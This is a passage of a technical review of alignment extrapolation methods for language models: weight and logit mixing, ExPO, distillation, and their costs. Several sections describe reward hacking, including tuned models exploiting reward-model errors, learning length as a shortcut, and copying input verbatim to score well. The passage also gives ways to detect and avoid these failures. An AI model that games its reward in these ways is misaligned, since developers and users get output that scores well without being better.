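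RELEX does not predict the actual weights well. Wei and colleagues compared its predicted weight change at step 500 with the real change. The cosine between them averaged only 0.35, and the predicted change was on average 2.7 times as long. Taken together, these averages imply that RELEX moved the weights roughly 95% as far in the true direction as training did, but also moved them sideways by about two and a half times the length of the true change. The extrapolated model's accuracy still matched the real run's, so most of the sideways movement must have been harmless to maths performance. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that rescaling weight changes at random did little damage. A good score from an extrapolated model is therefore poor evidence that the weights followed a straight line.

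### Learned rewards in place of checked answers

None of these papers tested preference tuning, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether training on a learned reward is equally linear. The closest case is their instruction-following run on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the median R² for weights was 0.811. In that run, a program rather than a learned reward model checked whether each response met the stated constraints.

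Preference tuning may slow down during training. In DPO, the factor that scales each pair's gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 once β times the difference between the log-ratios reaches 2. A KL penalty also resists further change more strongly as the policy moves away from the reference model, and many developers lower the learning rate during a run, whereas Wang and colleagues kept it constant. If tuning does slow down, the path could still be straight, but λ would no longer be proportional to the number of steps.

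A bigger difference is whether the later checkpoint would be an improvement. In RLVR, a developer can check the answers to held-out problems and stop extrapolating when accuracy falls. A learned reward only approximates what people want. If longer training would lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors, a model accurately extrapolated from that training would exploit them too, and choosing λ with the same reward model would not reveal the problem. The developer would need new human ratings, or at least a judge that does not share the reward model's errors.

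RELEX's noise removal also can't work with only an SFT checkpoint and an aligned one. SVD applied to a single change returns the same change, so RELEX would reduce to ordinary weight mixing. A developer could still keep only the largest components of each matrix's change, as Cai and colleagues did, but that approach failed with SFT and distillation, so it is risky to assume that preference tuning would behave like RLVR. Developers who run their own preference tuning can save the intermediate checkpoints and test RELEX on them.

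Weight extrapolation's advantage over logit extrapolation may not carry over to preference-tuned chat models either. Wei and colleagues started from pretrained models that had to learn both to reason and to format their answers as expected, and they probably used λ values of about 5 or more. Tests on those chat models have mostly used values of 2 or less, with a KL penalty large enough for λ to have its other meaning.

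## What goes wrong when the step is too long

In both weight space and logit space, almost every experiment that makes λ large enough ends with worse output. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* reports that accuracy rose and then fell as the weight step grew, and attributes the fall to errors in the estimated slope, which a longer step multiplies. A long step in logit space can also promote tokens to which both models assign very low probability, and a long step in weight space can produce a network that no longer works properly. In both spaces, a long step exaggerates whatever the tuning taught the model, including things its developers did not want.

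### Rare tokens

Logit mixing gives token i a probability proportional to

p1(i) · (p1(i) / p0(i))^(λ−1)

Each further unit of λ multiplies a token's unnormalized probability by the ratio of its probability under the aligned model to its probability under the SFT model, however small both are. Suppose the SFT model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.2999 and 0.0001, and the aligned model gives them 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001. The ratio is 0.86 for A, 1.33 for B and 10 for C.

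| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 48.7% | 50.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 56.6% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 40.5% | 43.2% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 10.8% | 86.4% |

Neither model gives C a probability above 0.1%, but the mixture at λ = 5 gives it 86%.

This may be correct, since C could be the first word of a refusal. If the aligned checkpoint were the exact optimum of its training objective, the tenfold rise would mean that the reward strongly favours C, and a model tuned at a fifth of the KL strength would also produce it most of the time.

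Training has little control over such small probabilities. When a training step raises the log-probability of another token, the gradient for C's logit is minus C's probability, or −0.0001, and C appears in only about one in 10,000 samples. C's logit therefore moves mostly as a side effect of weight changes made for other tokens. At λ = 1, a rise in C's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 changes the reward and the KL penalty too little for training to correct it.

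Even random side effects of tuning do harm, because a vocabulary has so many rare tokens. Suppose 50,000 of them share 0.5% of the SFT probability, and tuning shifts each one's logit at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, mixing then multiplies their total weight by exp(λ²/8). Their share of the probability becomes about 0.6% at λ = 1, 0.8% at λ = 2 and 10% at λ = 5, where one token in ten would be more or less random. Each bad token also makes the text after it worse, because both models have to continue from text that neither was likely to write.

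The garbled refusal that Liu and colleagues got from Zephyr at λ = 10 looks like this kind of failure, though that is only a guess. It has missing spaces and stray capitals, as in "circumstanceshould". Many tokenisers store a word with and without a preceding space as separate tokens, and the version without the space is rare in the middle of a sentence. Rounding errors in the logits may also have contributed, because the team loaded both checkpoints at 4-bit precision to save memory. If the two models' errors are independent and equally large, the mixture's error at λ = 10 is about 13 times as large as either model's. There is probably no single safe limit for λ, since the win rates of the team's much smaller summarisation models still tracked those of retrained models at λ = 10.

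Truncated sampling from the mixed distribution protects against bad tokens when the step is short, but it can make the output worse when the step is long. Two forms of it are top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Liu and colleagues used both, with k = 50 and p = 0.95, and Zephyr still produced its garbled refusal. The three-token example suggests why. At λ = 2, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes C. At λ = 5, C is the most probable token in the mixture, so the same rule keeps C and B and removes A, the token to which both models give the highest probability.

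Contrastive decoding, which generates text by subtracting a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong model's, has the same problem with rare tokens but a better rule for handling it. Its plausibility threshold uses only the strong model's probabilities and allows a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction, say a tenth, of the top token's. With the aligned checkpoint as the strong model, the cutoff in the example is 0.06. This excludes C at every λ, and at λ = 5 the mixture produces A 21% of the time and B 79%. The filter that Tao and colleagues used for logit extrapolation is similar.

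If the aligned model begins a refusal with a probability of only 0.01, the threshold filter will block that refusal at every λ, even if there was good reason for the tuning to raise its probability. The filtered mixture also no longer corresponds exactly to a change in the KL strength.

To check whether rare tokens are the problem, a developer can record the aligned model's probability for each token sampled from the mixture. If a growing share of these tokens falls below 0.001 as λ rises, and the text recovers when the threshold is on, rare tokens are very likely the cause. Weight mixing can promote the same rare tokens, because to first order it produces the same logits. But its logits do not change linearly with λ, so the rule of one more factor of 10 per unit of λ no longer holds.

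Diffusion models have a more extreme version of the problem. Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian, and mixing a reference model with variance s0² and an aligned model with variance s1² gives a Gaussian whose variance s² satisfies

1/s² = (1 − λ)/s0² + λ/s1²

Manujith and colleagues point out that the mixed covariance may stop being positive definite when λ is above 1. The right-hand side of this formula is then zero or negative, so there is no valid distribution to sample from. This can happen only if the aligned model's variance is at least λ/(λ − 1) times the other model's, which is 2 times at λ = 2 and 1.25 times at λ = 5. The ratio of the two densities then grows without limit as values become more extreme, and the mixture would put nearly all its probability on those values. A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the softmax always gives a valid distribution, even if it is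 a bad one.

However, the poor images that Manujith and colleagues got above λ = 1 probably have a different cause. In their main theorem, both models have the variance set by the noise schedule, so the mixture has that variance at every λ. Mixing changes only the mean, which moves λ times as far from the reference model's mean as the aligned model's mean does. The artefacts, which they compare to reward hacking, more likely come from the mean overshooting.

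### Weights outside the working range

Training adjusts a network's layers to work together at the weights it visits. Beyond the aligned checkpoint, each layer gets altered inputs from the altered layers below, and training hasn't kept those changes compatible. Extrapolating between models from different bases, as Zheng and colleagues did with one pair, can make the output collapse almost immediately. The useful range of step lengths is wider when the two models share a starting point.

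*Correctness vs Efficiency* measured that range for code models. Starting from one SFT checkpoint, the researchers trained separate models on programming-contest problems, with rewards that differed only in which tests a program had to pass. The strictest reward used every test, while the loosest used only those with inputs shorter than 100 characters, which slow brute-force programs can often pass.

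On hard problems, a stricter reward barely changed how many the models solved, but it changed how they failed. When a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on tests with inputs under 1,000 characters, 17.3% of its programs ran out of time or memory, and 37.5% crashed or gave a wrong answer. When it trained on all the tests, the figures were 8.7% and 49.0%.

The researchers then mixed the weights of a loosely trained and a strictly trained model, where a coefficient of 0 gives the loose model and 1 gives the strict one. As the coefficient rose from −0.5 to 1.5, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat, while time and memory failures fell and wrong answers rose. Beyond that range, the share solved dropped because more outputs contained no readable program. Usually the model had run out of tokens before producing one.

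The coefficient in this experiment differs from λ because neither end of the line is the SFT checkpoint. For a rough comparison, suppose the two models' updates from the SFT checkpoint are equally long and at right angles. A coefficient of 1.5 then gives a model 1.58 times as far from that checkpoint as either trained model, the same distance as λ = 1.58.

The collapse is gradual. At a coefficient of 2, the extrapolated model still solved 141 of the medium and hard problems that the strictly trained model solved, and its programs for them ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strictly trained model's. The extrapolated model was therefore still getting better at what the strict reward encouraged after its overall solve rate had begun to fall.

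Unreadable outputs increased in both directions of extrapolation, which suggests that the network itself was breaking down. If outputs had run out of tokens because training on one of the two rewards had made the model write more, extrapolating in one direction should have lengthened them and extrapolating in the other should have shortened them.

The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose outputs were mostly unreadable at coefficients below −1. The range also depends on the pair of checkpoints, even when the models are the same size. In a second experiment at this size, the researchers mixed a model trained to solve problems in a single attempt with one trained to solve them within eight attempts. At coefficients of −0.5 and 1.5, the mixtures already performed worse, both on a single attempt and over 100 attempts.

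Extrapolating fewer weights may allow a longer step. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the difference between the loosely and strictly trained weights was spread almost evenly over nearly all 64 layers, but swapping only the middle 32 layers between the two models reproduced the whole change in behaviour. Swapping the outer layers had little effect. Extrapolating only the middle layers would leave the others at values known to work. However, the swap used only trained values, so it doesn't by itself show that the model would still work after a longer step in the middle layers.

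A developer can test for this kind of damage at positions in ordinary text where the two checkpoints give nearly the same next-token probabilities. For moderate λ, logit mixing barely changes the probabilities at those positions, except for the rarest tokens. If weight mixing changes those probabilities a lot, the cause is curvature in the network, since the tuning had almost no effect there to amplify. This damage should also raise the loss on held-out text for all kinds of tokens, and the plausibility threshold shouldn't help much, because the model no longer ranks even the common tokens well.

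### Flaws that the tuning taught

A step can also be too long even if the model still writes fluently. For example, if preference tuning taught the model to write longer answers, extrapolation will make them longer still. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used to train the Zephyr models, the preferred responses average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can do fairly well on this data just by learning to favor longer responses.

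Logit mixing turns a modest change in length into a large one. Suppose the SFT model ends its response with probability 1/300 after each token and the aligned model with probability 1/400, so their responses average 300 and 400 tokens. Each unit of λ multiplies the length by about 4/3, so the mixture's responses average about 533 tokens at λ = 2 and 1,266 at λ = 5. Weight mixing has a similar effect as long as the logits are nearly linear in the weights.

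Zheng and colleagues plotted the length of ExPO's outputs against α for models trained on different shares of the preference data. With 40% of the data, even a very small α made the outputs much longer, without a lasting gain in reward. The same happened with 20% of the data when they raised the learning rate or the number of epochs.

The highest rewards generally came from outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, well above the 319-token average of the preferred responses. So even the best values of α probably lengthened the answers more than the labels justified.

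Length also accounts for part of ExPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Share of preference data | Gain in raw win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Controlling for length removes nearly two thirds of the gain for the model trained on 40% of the data, which fits Zheng and colleagues' view that this model had learned to use length as a shortcut. But it removes only about 15% of the gain for the fully trained model, which should have lost the most if more training simply taught more of the shortcut. The fully trained model may have lost less partly because its best α was smaller (0.3 against 0.5).

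Extrapolation can also amplify flaws other than length. Liu and colleagues tuned PaLM 2 to turn lists of arguments for and against a proposal into natural prose without adding anything. The reward model judged only whether a response contained invented content. Near λ = 0, the language model added a claim about low-income borrowers to a list of arguments about student debt. At λ = 2, it rewrote the list faithfully. At λ = 5, it copied both arguments word for word, with the fragments "301." and "text20" between them.

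Liu and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, and a verbatim copy would score well because it cannot contain anything new. The fragments look more like rare tokens, since a reward for adding nothing would hardly encourage them. A single response can therefore show two failures with different remedies. The plausibility threshold might remove "text20" but not the copying, because by then the model assigns high probability to the copied words.

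Interpolation can partly undo this kind of damage. Manujith and colleagues tuned an image model with too weak a penalty (β = 500), then mixed it with the reference model at λ = 0.25 to imitate tuning at β = 2000. The mixture recovered much of the detail and style of a model retrained at β = 2000, although individual images sometimes looked different.

Amplified flaws are the easiest of these problems to predict, because they usually begin before λ = 1. A developer can measure length, copying or agreement with the user's stated opinions at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. Anything that changes steadily over that range will probably keep changing beyond it. A flaw that comes from the tuning should appear under both weight mixing and logit mixing when the two have the same KL divergence from the SFT policy.

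### Choosing λ without exploiting the reward model

The reward implied by the tuning itself can't be used to select λ. For the exact geometric mixture, the average log-ratio changes with λ at the rate

d/dλ (average log-ratio) = variance of the log-ratio

where both the average and the variance are over responses from the mixture. A variance is never negative, so this score always favours the largest λ on offer. The reward used in RLHF training has a similar problem: with Liu and colleagues' reward for summary length, scores rose as the summaries got worse. They recommend choosing the strength with automated evaluators or human ratings instead.

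For ExPO, Zheng and colleagues chose α with a reward model that was not used to label the preference data or train the models. This is a sensible precaution, but separately trained reward models can still make the same mistakes, and scoring long answers too highly is a common one.

For example, suppose that the true quality of the responses is 2λ − λ², which peaks at λ = 1, and that the reward model adds λ to this because longer steps give longer answers. The score is then 3λ − λ², which peaks at λ = 1.5. A search that maximizes the score would choose λ = 1.5 instead of λ = 1, raising the score from 2 to 2.25 but lowering the true quality from 1 to 0.75. Scoring more prompts would not reveal the problem, because the average error does not depend on the number of prompts.

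A safer way to select λ would be the following:

1. Before scoring anything, set limits on average length, the share of unfinished responses, the loss on ordinary text and the drop in accuracy on tests such as GSM8K. Discard any λ that exceeds them.
2. Score the remaining values on held-out prompts, using a reward model trained on different preference data and correcting for length.
3. Choose the smallest λ whose score is close to the best one, allowing for sampling error.
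4. Compare the result with the aligned checkpoint on new prompts. Use human judges, or at least a model that had no role in the labelling, training or selection.

The third step lowers the score only slightly because the score is nearly flat around its peak. In the example above, accepting a score 0.1 below the best gives λ = 1.18, where the true quality is 0.97.

New prompts matter because even a choice made with objective tests may not transfer fully to them. *Correctness vs Efficiency* chose groups of five mixed models on one set of programming problems and tried them on a newer set. The groups beat the best single model only when they could generate and submit enough programs, and groups chosen directly on the newer set did better still. If human judges prefer the aligned checkpoint in the final comparison, the reward model used for selection is probably the problem, and searching more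 values of λ with it is unlikely to help.

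## Cost and practical requirements

A weight-mixed model needs the same decoding time and memory as the aligned checkpoint, whereas logit mixing doubles both, according to Liu and colleagues. The difference can be larger on a busy server.

### Memory and time for a 7B model

At 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB, and the two models needed for logit mixing take about 28 GB. The GPU must also hold the key-value cache, the vectors that the attention layers store for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Mistral 7B, Zephyr's base model, stores about 131 kB per token. Logit mixing needs two caches because the two checkpoints compute different vectors for the same text.

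| | Weight mixing | Logit mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 14 GB | 28 GB |
| Cache for a 4,096-token conversation | 0.54 GB | 1.07 GB |
| Arithmetic operations per token | about 14 billion | about 28 billion |
| Time to read the weights at 2 TB per second | 7 ms | 14 ms |
| Conversations that fit on an 80 GB GPU | about 120 | about 48 |

The last row ignores the memory that a serving program needs for other purposes. Logit mixing fits only 40% as many conversations because the second model takes up memory that caches could have used, and each conversation needs twice as much cache memory.

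When a GPU generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time reading weights, so the fourth row is a rough guide to the delay per token. Running the checkpoints side by side on two GPUs brings the delay back to about 7 ms but uses twice the hardware. Combining the two lists of logits takes almost no time.

### Changing λ

Building a weight-mixed model takes about as much arithmetic as generating two tokens. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the merging tool mergekit matches the tensors of the source models by name and combines them without retraining. Scoring the new model takes far more compute than building it, since 1,000 responses of 400 tokens each come to 400,000 tokens. Logit mixing doesn't require building a new model, but it doubles the compute needed for scoring, so weight mixing is usually the more efficient way to search for a good λ.

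Logit mixing is better when users need different values of λ at the same time, because each request can have its own λ. Weight mixing needs a separate 14 GB set of weights for each value, so three values take 42 GB, more than the two original checkpoints that logit mixing uses.

In logit space, λ can change in the middle of a conversation. Both checkpoints' caches remain valid because they depend on the text so far but not on λ. A weight-mixed model's cache is valid for only one set of weights, so changing λ means processing the whole conversation again.

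Adjusting λ by turn or by task can be useful. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* reports that keeping λ at 2 for the first turn and lowering it to between 0 and 0.7 for the second raised Qwen2.5 7B's second-turn MT-Bench score from 5.58 to between 7.39 and 7.71. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the TruthfulQA score from 56.37 to 61.05 but lowered the GSM8K score from 82.22 to 65.50, so a service might want a lower λ for arithmetic.

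If the developer did the preference tuning with LoRA, both methods need less memory. Weight mixing only has to multiply the LoRA correction by λ, so one copy of the SFT weights can serve many values of λ. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a large LoRA correction for Qwen2.5 7B had 308 million parameters, or about 0.6 GB. Logit mixing no longer needs a second full set of weights, but it still needs two caches and two passes through the network.

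### Which checkpoints and outputs each method needs

Weight mixing requires the weights of both models, and every tensor in one must have a counterpart of the same shape in the other. The two models also need a shared lineage, since ExPO collapsed on a pair with matching shapes but different pretrained bases.

Logit mixing requires the full list of logits from both models and a shared vocabulary, so that each subtraction uses two scores for the same token. The models can have different architectures, and their weights are not needed if the logits are available another way. An API that returns only the most likely tokens is not enough. If preference tuning raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1, that token will probably be missing from the SFT model's short list, and extrapolation changes such tokens most.

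*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) relaxes the vocabulary requirement by converting tokens to text and back. It mixes a specialist model with a small, safety-tuned one. When a token from the safety model corresponds to several tokens in the specialist's vocabulary, one variant skips it and another keeps only the first of them. The mixing coefficient stays between 0 and 1. A poor match between tokens could do more harm under extrapolation, which would multiply the resulting error.

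The more common obstacle is that many developers don't release an SFT checkpoint. Liu and colleagues suggest using a pretrained model as the reference instead, and mention Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, whose developers released both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. But with a pretrained reference, λ scales the effects of SFT and preference tuning together. It also no longer corresponds to a change in KL strength, because the KL penalty in preference tuning was measured against the SFT policy.

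### Retraining after the search

Liu and colleagues recommend retraining after a search. This requires one more training run, but users then need only one model. It worked for Zephyr at λ = 0.5.

The method seems to have worked much less well for extrapolation on Qwen2.5 7B. The main comparison in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* doesn't include a model retrained at half the KL strength, but Zhu and colleagues' table of training settings does. Both training runs used the same learning rate. The scores are win rates in per cent.

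| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO at β = 0.01 | 25.20 | 45.5 |
| DPO at β = 0.005 | 26.94 | 46.7 |
| Logit mixing at λ = 2 | 36.53 | 58.0 |

In the last two rows, mixing raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 12.5 points and retraining raised it by 1.2. The two gains would be equal if the theory held exactly. A likely reason for the gap is that one pass through the data at a low learning rate left both DPO models far from their optimum, so β had little effect on where training ended. A developer who retrained based on this search would have lost most of the improvement. The full training run took 3 hours 35 minutes, so it's worth comparing the retrained model with the mixture before discarding the second checkpoint.

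### Distilling the mixture into one model

Distillation avoids this problem by training a model directly on the mixed distribution. Zhu and colleagues start from the reference checkpoint and minimise, at each position in the training text,

KL(student ‖ softmax of h0 + λ(h1 − h0))

Training involves three models, but afterwards only the student has to run.

They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and on DeepScaleR, a version of it that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning on maths problems. That training had taken 3,800 GPU hours. The distillation took 200 steps with 16 examples each. In the table, the rows for λ = 0 and λ = 1 are the two original models, and scores are percentage accuracies.

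| λ | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | none |
| 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17.4% |
| 1 | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 33.9% |
| 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 37.50 | 28.33 | 84.98 | 42.1% |
| 5 | 31.25 | 27.50 | 83.95 | 47.8% |
| 10 | 29.58 | 25.00 | 81.58 | 50.8% |

Extrapolating to λ = 2 shortened the solutions with little loss of accuracy. The gain on AIME24 at λ = 1.5 was about one extra problem out of 30, so it could easily be chance. A second round of distillation, with the first student in place of the aligned model, reduced the number of tokens by 54.6%. Accuracy on AIME24 was then 8 points below DeepScaleR's, so Zhu and colleagues' claim of no loss in performance is roughly true only relative to the original DeepSeek model.

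The comparison does not include sampling directly from the two-model mixture, so we can't tell how closely the students matched it. At λ = 10 the student still solved most of the MATH-500 problems, whereas Zephyr's logit mixture produced garbled words at that value. Perhaps 200 steps were too few for the student to fully match the mixture.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distils on responses that the student generates. Training maximises λ times the log-ratio between teacher and reference, minus the student's KL divergence from the reference. The optimum is the geometric mixture over whole responses, so in principle this training could avoid the error from normalising at each token. But on-policy distillation commonly credits each token only with its immediate reward, and the optimum is then the token-wise mixture, which has that error.

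One experiment used reinforcement learning to train specialist versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then distilled them back into the original. Distillation with λ above 1 was the only method tested that produced a single model consistently better than all the specialists. Ordinary distillation and ExPO did not, although ExPO involves no training and needs much less compute.

A distilled model has a fixed λ, so changing it requires another training run. *REOPD* (2026) states that λ needs to be selected separately for each training setting, and that using the same λ for every token can amplify extreme values of the log-ratio.

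### Two paths through one network

Zhu and colleagues add one layer to the model, which keeps λ adjustable without a second full set of weights. The new layer starts as a copy of the bottom layer with its output matrices set to zero, so it initially passes its input through unchanged. To generate text, the program runs the network both with and without the new layer and mixes the two lists of logits.

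For Qwen2.5 7B, the new layer has 222 million parameters, or about 0.4 GB, and training it took 50 minutes. But both paths go through all the original layers, so the cache and the arithmetic per token still double. In the earlier example, about 61 conversations would fit on the GPU, compared with 48 for two full models and 120 for weight mixing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that throughput may fall. A single user might notice little delay, because a program can run both paths in one batch and read the shared weights once.

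The table compares this design with ordinary logit mixing of two fully trained models, both at λ = 2.

| Model | Arena-Hard, two models | Arena-Hard, one network | MT-Bench second turn, two models | MT-Bench second turn, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.9 | 15.3 | 6.59 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8 | 21.8 | 5.30 | 6.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.0 | 50.3 | 8.28 | 5.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3 | 34.3 | 7.45 | 7.04 |

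The single network did better at the two smaller sizes and worse at the two larger ones. (The paper also gives AlpacaEval scores, but those for logit mixing are identical for the two smaller models, which looks like a copying error.)

The second-turn scores for Qwen2.5 7B cast doubt on Zhu and colleagues' explanation that single-turn preference data caused the decline. With full DPO on the same data, logit mixing raised the second-turn score from 7.80 at λ = 1 to 8.28 at λ = 2. Training only one layer probably contributed to the decline.

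Zhu and colleagues also suggest using the layer, which takes less compute to train, to choose settings for full DPO. Of the four combinations of β and learning rate they tried on Qwen2.5 7B, the same one was best for both the layer and full DPO. But the layer's second-best combination, which gave it an Arena-Hard win rate of 39.9%, gave only 9.7% under full DPO.

### Consulting the second model only at uncertain tokens

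Another way to save time is to run the second model only where the first is unsure. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) studies this with small aligned models that guide larger pretrained ones. It starts from Nudging, an earlier method that uses the small model's token whenever the large model's top probability is below 0.4.

The results varied widely. A small Qwen model guiding a larger one failed on all six benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, general knowledge, science questions, truthfulness and safety. One of the two other pretrained models scored 58% on TruthfulQA on its own, but no more than 51% with any small model's guidance. Performance also tended to be worse when the small model intervened more often, particularly above about 20% of tokens, but simply capping interventions at 15% lowered accuracy further.

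Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain tokens and gives more weight to the more confident model. Their reported improvement of up to 50% over Nudging comes from a safety test with 100 prompts, where the score rose from 0.10 to 0.15. But on the full test sets, the three pairs they checked gained between 0 and 2 percentage points, within the margin of error. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which a ranking model steers the text only when the next-token distribution is spread out enough, and does so more strongly when the language model is more uncertain.

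Selective intervention saves less than the intervention rate suggests. Both models stay in memory, and before each intervention, the second model has to process all the tokens generated since the previous intervention. It can process them together, though, so it reads its weights less often. If it intervened at every fifth token, the 14 ms in the earlier example would fall to about 8.4 ms.

None of these experiments extrapolates from an SFT model through its aligned successor. In that setting, the rule would change the policy as well as the amount of compute. Suppose the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.99 and "Sorry" 0.01, while the SFT model gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001. Logit mixing at λ = 2 would begin with "Sorry" about half the time. A program that skips the SFT model whenever the aligned model is confident would skip it here, and would begin with "Sorry" only 1% of the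 time.

### Checkpoint merging in released models

Recent technical reports describe merging weights as part of ordinary development. According to *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), ServiceNow built the final version of its 15-billion-parameter reasoning model by averaging three checkpoints from the SFT and reinforcement learning stages, weighted 30%, 30% and 40%. ServiceNow had also averaged three checkpoints from an earlier training stage and merged SFT models that specialised in different subjects. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), on models for finance and the Thai language, describes a weighted average of checkpoints with a common base.

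*Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) applies WiSE-FT to language models by averaging an SFT checkpoint equally with the model it started from. It notes that this can recover lost abilities without adding inference compute. These examples all average existing checkpoints, so they show developers using interpolation, not extrapolation.

Developers who test merging do not always use it in the released model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merged checkpoints from late in pretraining, using both equal weights and weights that favoured later checkpoints, but kept a single unmerged checkpoint as the primary base model.
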